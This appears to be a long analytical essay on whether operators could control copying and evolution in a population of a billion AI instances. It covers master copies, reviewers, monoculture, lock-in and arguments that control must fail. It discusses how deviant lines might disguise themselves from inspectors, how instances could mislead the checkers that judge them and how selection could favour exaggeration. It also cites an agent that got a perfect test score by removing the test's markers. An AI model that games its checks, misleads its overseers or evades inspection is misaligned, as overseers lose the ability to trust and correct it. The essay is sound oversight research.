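Rana and Singh want to add the question "Can this system become a lineage?" to the usual ones about capability. They call their conditions thresholds, but none includes a number. Regulators could use a numerical threshold suggested by the mathematics of spread, which an unapproved variant would cross if it left more than one lasting successor on average, counting both copies and instances converted by messages. Lineage records would supply much of the data for calculating that average.

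### How learning reopens inheritance

Suppose each of the billion instances submits one note a week for the master, and one note in a million is harmful. Reviewers accept every harmless note and miss one harmful note in a thousand, so one of the 1,000 harmful notes submitted each week gets through. Every instance has that note a week later, whereas without a master it would begin in a single line and probably die out. The master makes inherited harm much rarer but spreads each case to the whole population.

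Reviewers could accept far fewer notes for review. If they reviewed only 1,000 a week, chosen at random, a harmful one would reach them about once in 19 years and get past them about once in 19,000 years. But reviewers would choose the most promising notes, and a note that exaggerates its benefits looks more promising than an honest one. If this made harmful notes 1,000 times as likely to be chosen, one would get past reviewers about every 19 years.

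Once notes return to the master, they can evolve. For example, an instance might truthfully note that reviewers accept confident findings more often than cautious ones. Every new instance reads the note and writes more confidently, and the accepted notes add more examples of the style. The advice spreads this way even though no instance has reproduced. Selection then favours whatever the reviewers tend to approve, including claims they can't check. Reviewers who start from the latest master absorb the same advice. Operators could start them from an older version instead, but someone would still need to monitor the reviewers.

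Operators might instead retrain the master's weights on the instances' work. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output exactly follows a standard model of drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the previous one. If only one text in the training sample mentions a rare side effect, the next sample of the same size has about a 37% chance of omitting it.

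Adding verified real data counteracts this loss, and Gilestro finds that the benefit depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the data. Doubling the sample size halves the effect of chance, but it also halves the share that a fixed number of real examples makes up, so the balance between the two stays the same. In this model, a thousand checked patient records would help as much among a billion AI-written texts as among a million.

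Gilestro also compared ways of combining models with different specialities. Training a successor on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents. Keeping each parent's strongest contribution preserved that benefit, and merged language models outperformed every parent. But a method that preserves a specialist's best skill might also preserve its worst habit, which averaging would dilute. Merging can also be impossible if the specialists have learned conflicting conventions. Operators who wanted malaria and cancer teams to contribute to one master copy would need to keep the teams' conventions compatible.

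### Copying in practice in late 2026

Developers control the copying of some parts of an AI system much more tightly than others.

| What someone copies | Who can copy it | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of closed models | The developer and any cloud partners that host them | Restricted access to servers |
| Published weights | Anyone | A hash that shows whether a download is intact |
| Prompts, memories and tools | Whoever runs the agent, and sometimes the agent itself | Whatever the operator has set up |

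OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or their partners control. Customers send requests and receive answers without ever holding the weights. This resembles the broadcast architecture, and the released weight file serves as a master because ordinary conversations don't alter it. However, models still descend from earlier models from one release to the next. Gilestro notes that developers already specialise models, retrain them on the output of other models and merge their weights.

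An agent's prompt and memory have no comparable master copy unless its operator creates one. Rana and Singh wrote in July 2026 that many current governance frameworks focus on factors such as intended use, capability, human oversight and cybersecurity, which aren't enough to show when a system has become evolvable.

Published weights are the clearest limit on any plan to control copying. Anyone who has downloaded them can retrain them, merge them with other models and run as many instances as they can afford. A hash lets users check that they have the original, but it doesn't stop anyone from running an altered version. The developer also can't recall copies that are already on other people's computers. If a million people ran a published model and 99.99% of them followed every rule, the other 100 people would still break at least one.

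The same would be true if the weights behind the billion instances leaked. The operators could still start all their own instances from the master, but they could not control the copies that others made.

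## What it costs to stop evolution

A master copy that never changed would end evolution almost completely in the data centres that used it, but it would prevent the copies from improving. Bostrom said that preventing evolution completely might require a static society, which he called a "fossilized world" and considered undesirable in itself. Unchanging copies would also do their work badly, for several reasons.

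### Slower adaptation

Lo and Zhao measure how much growth a population loses when its behaviour no longer suits its surroundings. In their model, every member chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, the same one for everybody. Members who chose it leave *m* offspring each, and the others leave none.

Let *p* be the probability that a particular action succeeds, and *f* the probability that a member chooses it. A large population multiplies by *mf* when that action succeeds and by *m*(1 − *f*) when it fails. In the long run, it grows fastest if *f* equals *p*. Always choosing the likelier action would work better in most generations, but the population would die out the first time that action failed. Any value of *f* other than *p* reduces growth, on a logarithmic scale, by

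*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

per generation. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the surroundings with the population's behaviour. A rival with the best behaviour grows *e*ᴰ times as fast on average.

Suppose hospitals want vaccines in 90% of weeks and drugs in the rest, and operators copy only the instances that worked on what the hospitals wanted. A population that operators froze when both were equally likely still chooses vaccines half the time. Then

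*D* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368,

and an adapted rival grows about 1.44 times as fast each generation. After ten generations, it has grown about 40 times as much as the frozen population.

| Chance that an instance chooses vaccines | Growth lost, *D* | Growth of an adapted rival relative to this population |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 | 1.44 times as fast |
| 80% | 0.037 | 1.04 times |
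| 90% | 0 | The same |
| 99% | 0.144 | 1.16 times |
| 100% | Unlimited | This population dies out the first time hospitals want drugs |

Lo and Zhao also simulated how long a population takes to recover lost growth. They raised one action's chance of success from 40% to 60% when only one member in 10,000 had the new best behaviour. Under Darwinian evolution, that member's descendants had to outgrow the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learned, closing 10% of the remaining gap to that behaviour in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, they also tried variants of themselves, each closing up to half of the gap, and kept the best.

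| How the population adapts | Generations to recover 99% of the lost growth | Time at one week per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with no adapted member | Never | Never |
| Darwinian | 145 | Nearly 3 years |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 5 months |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 | 6 weeks |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 | 4 weeks |

This order holds only if learning is effective enough. When each generation closed 1% of the gap, Lamarckian adaptation took 223 generations, longer than Darwinian adaptation. Slow learning reduces the advantage of members who are already adapted, so they spread less.

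### Discarded learning

The rate of inherited learning depends on how much instances learn and how much of that reaches their successors. If instances could close 10% of the gap each week, but reviewers let only a tenth of that learning into the master copy, the rate would fall to 1% a week and recovery would take more than four years instead of five months. The loss would be much smaller if reviewers could recognise the most useful tenth.

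### Why selection may not preserve useful variation

Operators might hope to avoid these losses by letting selection decide how much the instances vary. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, using self-copying programs in Avida. Each population of 3,600 programs evolved at a fixed mutation rate for about 15,000 generations. The populations that adapted best had about 4.6 mutations per program per generation.

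When the mutation rate could itself evolve, it fell far below this level, even when it started higher. These populations ended up billions of times less fit than those that kept the best rate. In direct competition, programs that never mutated drove out programs with the best long-term rate in all 50 runs, each in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations with any effect were harmful, so a high mutation rate hurt programs immediately, while its benefits came later. Hintze's frozen populations are another example of selection favouring exact copying.

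Selection reached nearly the best rate in a simpler setup where programs could improve by small steps. It failed when programs had to pass through several worse versions to reach a better one. AI designers can plan a route through worse versions, so this result applies most strongly to random changes. But operators who judged lines of instances by a few weeks' results could repeat the mistake, because the lines that experimented would look worse than the rest.

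The best amount of variation depends on how quickly conditions change. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that a population whose members all have the best behaviour needs no new variation while its environment stays constant. In the model of protein evolution in *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, selection favoured larger mutations when conditions changed faster or by more. Conditions in medicine keep changing because bacteria and viruses evolve whether or not the AI instances do.

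### Weaknesses that every copy shares

When all copies are identical, whatever defeats one can defeat them all. Security researchers call this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives the example of a computer network running identical software, which a single exploit can compromise. If one message could make an instance hand over its hardware, an attacker could send the same message to the other 999,999,999 instances.

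Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. Agents that use the same model and prompt often make the same systematic errors. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) represents this with a correlation ρ between any two agents' errors. If all pairs have the same correlation, averaging the estimates of *n* agents is only as good as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a billion instances are worth about ten independent ones.

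In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested teams of instances of one model. In one experiment, an instance wrote code and four others reviewed it over five rounds. Teamwork reduced security flaws by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common in the code that reviewers approved. In another experiment, four instances assessed job applicants, and the researchers gave one of them biased instructions for two rounds. The others adopted the bias and kept it after those instructions ended. Operators who removed a deviant instance might still have to correct its influence on the others.

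Different models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared more errors. When one model judged others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially if they came from the same company.

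Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed, after accounting for difficulty. But the method measures difficulty by how many models fail, so a weakness the models share can look like a hard question. For example, when the analysis included only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed unrelated, but similarities appeared as models from other companies were added. Inspectors who compared the billion instances only with each other could make the same mistake. If every instance missed a drug's side effect, the inspectors could conclude that it was impossible to spot.

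### Computing spent on checks

Checks use computing power that instances could otherwise use for medical research. Comparing hashes takes little, but reading a billion memory files every week takes a lot. If one instance in ten spent all its time inspecting the others, the population would do about 10% less research.

Accurate copying can put viruses at a disadvantage too. In *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*, Pfeiffer and Kirkegaard (2005) studied a strain of poliovirus that copies its genes unusually accurately. They gave this strain and the ordinary one a harmful mutation that a further mutation could reverse. The accurate strain lost to the ordinary one even when it started with ten times as many viruses.

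This may not be a cost of slower adaptation. *Why are RNA virus mutation rates so damn high?* points out that the mutation that makes copying accurate may have other harmful effects. Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues (2018), in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence*, attribute an RNA virus's mutation rate to a trade-off between speed and accuracy. If accurate copying is slower, an accurate strain can lose to a faster one even when it has nothing to adapt to. Operators of AI copies would face this trade-off mainly when they reviewed memories and notes, because software can check exact copies quickly.

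### A mistaken goal that nobody can correct

If the operators defined disease with a list that left out chronic pain, every instance would neglect it. If one instance noticed the omission and began working on chronic pain, inspectors would compare it with the original, classify it as deviant and delete it. Stricter enforcement of the original goal would therefore make the mistake last longer. Bostrom warns that a singleton could similarly make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

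Letting the instances improve themselves wouldn't solve this if they used a mistaken standard. In the hospital example, suppose reviewers reward instances for choosing vaccines 99% of the time, although 90% would be best. As in Lo and Zhao's model of a wrong standard, the instances would settle on 99%, and faster search would only get them there sooner. By the measure in the table, they would then do worse than a population frozen at 80%, despite high scores from the reviewers. Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using tools by removing the markers the test relied on.

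In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can eventually correct the error, because the instances that succeed in the real environment are the ones that leave offspring. A frozen population can't correct it this way. Suppose one instance in 10,000 already has the best behaviour. If the others have settled at 99%, its descendants match them in number after about 64 generations. If they have settled at 91%, this takes about 15,600 generations, or 300 years at one generation a week, although such a small error also does little harm.

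This kind of correction would help the billion instances only if operators copied them according to how many patients they cured. If instances got more copies by persuading operators, selection would favour persuasion instead. The changes prevented by stopping evolution might therefore have made the goal worse. People could still correct the omission of chronic pain by changing the master copy, if they discovered the mistake and still had the authority to fix it.

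### A population without rivals

The 1.44 figure compares a frozen population with a rival. If the billion instances were a singleton, they would have no rival to replace them, though slow adaptation would still mean fewer cures.

They could still fail. In Lo and Zhao's model, the population frozen at 50% multiplies by 0.5*m* per generation, where *m* is the number of copies each successful instance leaves, while the best behaviour gives an average of about 0.72*m*. If *m* is 3, both populations grow. If it is 1.5, the frozen population shrinks by a quarter each generation and dies out even without a rival, while an adapted one grows by about 8%. A singleton can therefore survive being inefficient only while it has resources to spare.

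Shared weaknesses endanger a singleton more than inefficiency does. Suppose each week has a one in 10,000 chance of an event that no copy can survive, such as an attack on a flaw in their common software. The population would have about a 59% chance of lasting a century. If it failed, no other power could continue its work.

A singleton doesn't have to be static. Bostrom says it could allow novelty and experiments because it could step in later if a development became harmful. It would have to notice the harm in time to act.

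### Substitutes for blind variation

Operators could also stop the instances from evolving while continuing to improve the master copy themselves. They have three main ways to do this, but each brings back some of the danger they were trying to avoid.

#### Deliberate design

Designers can make large changes and accept temporary setbacks, so they can reach improvements that random mutation would probably miss. They can also respond to a new disease before any instance has failed to treat it. But their changes are only as good as the standard they use to judge them, and a mistake goes into every new instance at once. If the designers are AI instances too, they may share the weaknesses they are supposed to fix.

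#### Trials in isolation

Operators could test new versions in a closed data centre, keep the best one and delete the rest. This prevents failed versions from spreading, but it brings back selection among the candidates. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way to cheat the test, and any that cheats gets the top score. Operators who keep the best of five candidates would then keep a cheat about 0.5% of the time, rising to 63% if they choose from a thousand.

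A small trial may be enough. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, recovery took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five, and about 3.7 with twenty. If each variant cost a twentieth as much as a generation's learning, five was also the cheapest option. The benefit levels off because no single variant can close more than half of the gap. On easier problems, where one variant can close almost all of the gap, larger trials help more and operators would be more tempted to run them.

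#### Planned diversity

Copies can behave differently without inheriting differences. In Lo and Zhao's model, members with the same inherited behaviour split between the two actions because each chooses partly at random. Operators could similarly draw lots to assign each new instance to vaccines or drugs, and draw again for each of its copies. This protects the population if one approach fails, but not if the shared weights have a flaw. When Ganesh and colleagues reran their teams with different random choices, the results varied but the shared failures remained.

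Protecting against such flaws requires different designs. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of programs written for the same task and counted a failure only when both programs failed on the same input. The table shows the factor by which pairing reduced the failure rate, compared with single programs, for two of the tasks.

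| Pair | Number-sequence task, single programs fail once in 10,000 inputs | Factorial task, single programs fail once in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-written programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI-written programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Pairing human and AI work gave the best results on both tasks, but the factorial pairs still failed far more often than independent programs would. Using several AI companies may also provide less diversity than it seems. Ganesh and colleagues found that teams of models from different families still had shared blind spots. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting the companies that made them. For the billion instances, operators could test several master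 copies on the same difficult cases and keep a combination that rarely failed together.

However, using different master copies brings back inherited differences. If operators made more instances from whichever master got the best results, selection would begin again among the masters, and it would also favor any talent for exaggerating results. Operators could prevent this by giving each of ten masters a fixed share of 100 million instances, whatever its results. But a poor master would then keep its share until someone replaced it, and the masters might interpret the shared goal differently. Operators would also have to protect ten reference versions instead of one.

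## Whether control over copying could last

Operators would have to protect their master copies for as long as the population ran, which could be far longer than any human institution has lasted. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), makes the strongest case that this is possible. It argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work that people can, could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years or more.

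### Storing a goal and a mind that understands it

Their argument for this stability has three parts:

- AGI makes it possible to store complicated values digitally.
- Error correction can keep the stored values exact, because computers can compare many copies and restore any that have changed.
- Copies in many places survive local disasters.

The operators of the billion instances could keep the original in ten vaults, each of which might have a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year. If the vaults failed independently and the operators replaced lost ones every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion, so the arrangement would almost never end because the files were lost.

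In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power might train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over the police and armed forces, and store copies of its weights in several places. Because the working AGIs would learn and change, the power would periodically reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. Operators of the billion instances could likewise start the original once a year, have it examine the current master copy and the inspectors, and then shut it down without saving any changes.

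MacAskill also expects fewer disruptions than in the past. AI rulers needn't die as human rulers do, and they could choose their successors' values more precisely by designing them. Society might eventually discover nearly every possible technology, after which new inventions would no longer upset established powers.

All this depends on developers being able to give an AGI the intended goal. The institution must also be safe from rivals, either because it is a singleton, as Bostrom recommended, or because defence is much easier than attack. Rival powers might instead sign a treaty that AGIs enforce, if each side could understand the other's AI systems well enough to verify what they would do.

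Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could still interrupt such an institution. For example, invaders could overthrow it, or its own members could decide to change it. A deviant line of instances that planned its own spread would also be acting intelligently, so exact storage can't rule it out. MacAskill isn't confident that lasting control will happen either, though he thinks it fairly likely that events this century will have extremely persistent effects.

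### The argument that control must fail

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, think instead that no controller can model and correct every effect of machinery that maintains itself, so selection will keep favouring whatever the machinery needs. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on their theory, presents such control as impossible in principle.

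Will Petillo, who takes no position on whether the theory is true, summarises it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. The part that concerns goals has six steps:

1. No system can fully sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even it can't foresee.
3. As a result, some of its parts eventually favour growth more than the system intended.
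4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals would take more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the rest.

Three further steps in the argument lead to the conclusion that humans would go extinct, because machines and living things need incompatible conditions and machines have the advantage. A population of AI copies could lose its shared goal even if those steps were wrong.

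Ellen extends inheritance from software to hardware. Parts wear out, and other parts must build their replacements. If instances ran the factories, a sensor with a slight fault might cause a factory to order more sensors of the same kind, and no check on the weights would detect this. Ellen therefore treats even a single superintelligence as a population of parts, as Hanson did in 1998. Ellen argues that anyone who denies that such a system evolves would have to assume that none of its countless variants ever has any advantage.

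Some evolution would occur, but it might be too slow to matter. If operators replace hardware every five years, a variant with a 1% advantage needs about 10,000 years to grow from one part in a billion to half the total. With an advantage of one in a million, it needs about 100 million years.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about control in step 5. Petillo offers a comparison to support it but doesn't try to prove it. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but the gas's pressure is predictable because the molecules' movements average out. When three bodies orbit each other, however, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow until predictions fail. If an AI's effects on the world are more like the orbits, no amount of modelling will keep them under control.

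But a controller only has to remove harmful variants faster than they multiply, which takes much less knowledge than predicting every effect. Human bodies usually manage this for decades, although no immune cell understands what a mutation does. Limits on prediction therefore aren't enough to establish step 5. Landry and Ellen would need to show that some harmful variants always grow faster than any controller can find and remove them.

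### Objections and replies

A commenter on Petillo's summary objected that small errors needn't build up. The commenter argued that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates by operating them well within their limits and adding backups, and that a superintelligence should be better at this. A defender of the theory cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite inspection rules and extra scrutiny after two earlier crashes. The incident is good evidence that several small lapses can combine to defeat a control system. But the aircraft landed safely and regulators grounded similar ones for inspection, so people also detected and corrected the failure.

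Other critics doubt the timescale. One expects selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AI so good at limiting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies. Ellen estimates that humans would go extinct at most hundreds of years after fully autonomous AI appears, partly because code can spread between machines without waiting for a new generation of hardware. Ellen also cites a long-running trend in energy use that, if it continued, would produce enough waste heat to melt lead at the Earth's surface in under 400 years. That trend is little evidence of how fast variants would spread among AI systems, and Ellen has left calculating evolutionary rates to others.

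Another proposal is an AI that works like an immune system, supervising all other AI systems and stopping any part that begins to multiply out of control. The critic who suggested it accepted that people would have to build it deliberately, and that it would have to succeed every time because a single failure would be enough for a runaway replicator to win.

Ellen replied that natural immune systems evolved because they help their hosts survive. An immune system that restrained machines for the sake of humans would slow the machines' reproduction, so selection would remove it. This reply is strong if many AI populations compete, because those without the restraint would grow faster. It is weaker for a population without rivals, where the immune system would disappear only if parts that disabled it multiplied, and those are the parts it would be meant to detect.

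Ellen's better point is that many variants would help the machinery that runs them, much as gut bacteria help people. If some of the billion instances developed a habit of spending more time on maintenance, data centres could become more reliable, but those instances would have less time for patients. An immune system that looked only for damage would let the habit spread, so it would also need to measure how many patients the instances cured.

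### Checking the checkers

Landry and Ellen also argue that any controller can develop errors, so it needs a controller of its own, and so on without end. One critic replied that redundancy could stop the regress. A controller with many identical copies could remain unchanged while it directed other systems that learn but can't act independently.

The copies could check each other, so that none of them needs a superior. Suppose each checker has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in any week. At the end of the week, the checkers compare themselves, and the majority version replaces any that differ. If a corrupted majority means permanent failure and the checkers fail independently, the results are as follows:

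| Number of checkers | Chance per week that most are corrupt | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically none |
| 3 | 3 in a million | Practically none |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 59% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 99.8% |

Adding a few checkers greatly reduces the risk of failure, but only when checkers fail independently. If there is also a one in a million chance each week that a single flaw corrupts them all, the arrangement has an even chance of failing within about 13,000 years, however many checkers there are.

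Natural selection cannot act on these checkers if operators follow the earlier rule for inspectors, starting each one from the stored original and never copying one that has been working. If operators instead copied whichever instances seemed to be the best inspectors, the checkers would start to evolve like the other AI copies.

Mutual checking therefore ends the regress for stored files, where an error is any difference from the original, but not for learning. Ellen points out that errors become harder to define at higher levels. A flipped bit is wrong in any context, but whether a sentence is harmful depends on what surrounds it, and a neural network can contain behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Shulman accepts part of this. He says error correction can keep the same programs available for aeons to evaluate later changes, but doesn't itself cover every change that could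 come from learning.

The original would eventually have to judge work that it didn't understand. After 10,000 years of research, the instances might treat diseases by methods that nobody could have explained when the original was trained. Someone would have to explain the work to it, and the obvious candidates are the instances it is supposed to judge. They could influence its verdict by choosing what to tell it, just as misleading reports could influence human operators.

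The original could instead approve a slightly more knowledgeable checker, which would approve the next, and so on. Each checker would understand the one it was judging, but small mistakes could build up along the chain, as they would if inspectors compared new instances only with their parents. Operators could reduce the risk by having several fresh copies of the original study the raw evidence independently and compare conclusions. This would take much longer than a briefing, and the copies could still share a mistake from the original.

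### A stored goal whose meaning changes

The way instances apply the goal can change even if its wording never does. The billion instances might have perfect copies of the instruction to cure diseases and still have to decide whether ageing is a disease, or whether uploading a dying patient counts as a cure. These decisions become precedents for later ones.

Suppose the original classified each of 1,000 borderline conditions as a disease or not. If each classification has a 1% chance of being reversed every century, only about 57% will match the original's after 10,000 years, close to the 50% expected if the instances had tossed coins. The classification of clear cases such as malaria could stay the same throughout.

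Selection could push these changes in one direction. If operators gave more hardware to teams with more patients, teams that counted ageing as a disease would grow, and their interpretation would spread. No file would have changed, and every team could believe it was following the original instruction.

Storing a mind as well as a text is meant to prevent this, because the original can say what it meant. Consulting the original works best on questions it had already considered. On new questions, its answer may depend on which facts it learns first or how the question is worded. Operators could start many copies of the original, vary the order of the facts and the wording of the question, and treat an answer as settled only if nearly all the copies agreed. If they disagreed, the original goal would not settle the question.

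A goal can survive a change in how it is interpreted. MacAskill counts values that contain a method for their own revision among those that last. He suggests that the US Constitution has preserved some of its founders' liberal values for over 250 years in a modified but recognisable form. If the original AI would endorse a new interpretation after learning the relevant facts, the instances that adopt it have arguably kept their goal.

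Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a more extreme safeguard: preventing any reasoning that might change an institution's values, even if this halts progress in philosophy. A reader objected that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so it may be hard to stop philosophical progress without also stopping technological progress. For example, instances that were forbidden to think about what counts as a patient couldn't decide whether to treat an upload.

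### How small the risk would have to be

If the chance of irreversible failure is *q* every year, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *q*)ᵀ. An even chance of lasting a million years therefore requires

*q* = 1 − 0.5^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.00000069,

or about 7 in 10 million.

| Time to last | Highest yearly risk for an even chance | Highest yearly risk for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 7 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
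| 10,000 years | 7 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

Operators could hardly confirm such a low risk from experience. A century without failure would give 95% confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 3%. Confirming a yearly risk below 7 in 10 million at the same confidence would take about 4.3 million years without a failure. Operators could run many simulated populations in parallel, but these would test only the dangers somebody had thought to simulate.

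The risk needn't stay constant, though. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods cover more than a million years. If each period carries a 4% risk of losing control, the government has about a 50% chance of surviving all of them. With a 4% risk every decade, it would almost certainly lose control within a few thousand years. If the risk starts at 4% and halves with each period, the chance of never losing control is about 92%.

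Control over copying could last indefinitely only if every source of risk keeps shrinking. A constant risk of one in a million per year, perhaps from a kind of attack nobody can anticipate, would limit the chance of lasting a million years to 37%.

### Failures that someone can reverse

A failure that operators detect and undo doesn't end their control. If serious failures happen at a rate *f* per year and operators reverse a fraction *r* of them, the yearly risk of irreversible failure is about *f*(1 − *r*). For an even chance of lasting a million years, they need the following success rates:

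| Serious failures | Share that operators must reverse |
|---|---|
| One a year | 99.99993% |
| One a century | 99.993% |
| One every 10,000 years | 99.3% |

If a serious failure happens once a century, recovery can fail no more than about once in 14,400 attempts. Five independent recovery methods that each work 90% of the time would be enough, since all five would fail together only once in 100,000 attempts.

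Slow failures give operators many chances to respond. In the earlier example, a deviant line with a 10% copying advantage took 217 weeks to reach half of the population. If inspectors have only a 5% chance of noticing the line in any week, their chance of missing it for all 217 weeks is 0.95²¹⁷, or about 1 in 68,000. If one such line arises each century, and inspectors can stop any line they notice before it reaches half, the population has about an 86% chance of lasting a million years.

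That result assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to catch a deviant line. If one line in a thousand inherits a disguise that inspectors can never see through, extra weeks of inspection don't help. The yearly risk rises to about 1 in 100,000, and the population has only an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years. Long-term control therefore depends more on whether any disguise always escapes inspection than on how often inspectors miss the others. New inspection methods could expose an old disguise, but only if operators introduced them before the disguised line controlled the inspectors.

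Reversing failures also requires someone with the authority to replace a master copy, and that person could misuse that authority. If the chance of irreversible misuse were 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be a 50% chance of losing control within about 6,900 years. Removing the authority would eliminate this risk, but then nobody could correct a goal that was wrong from the start.
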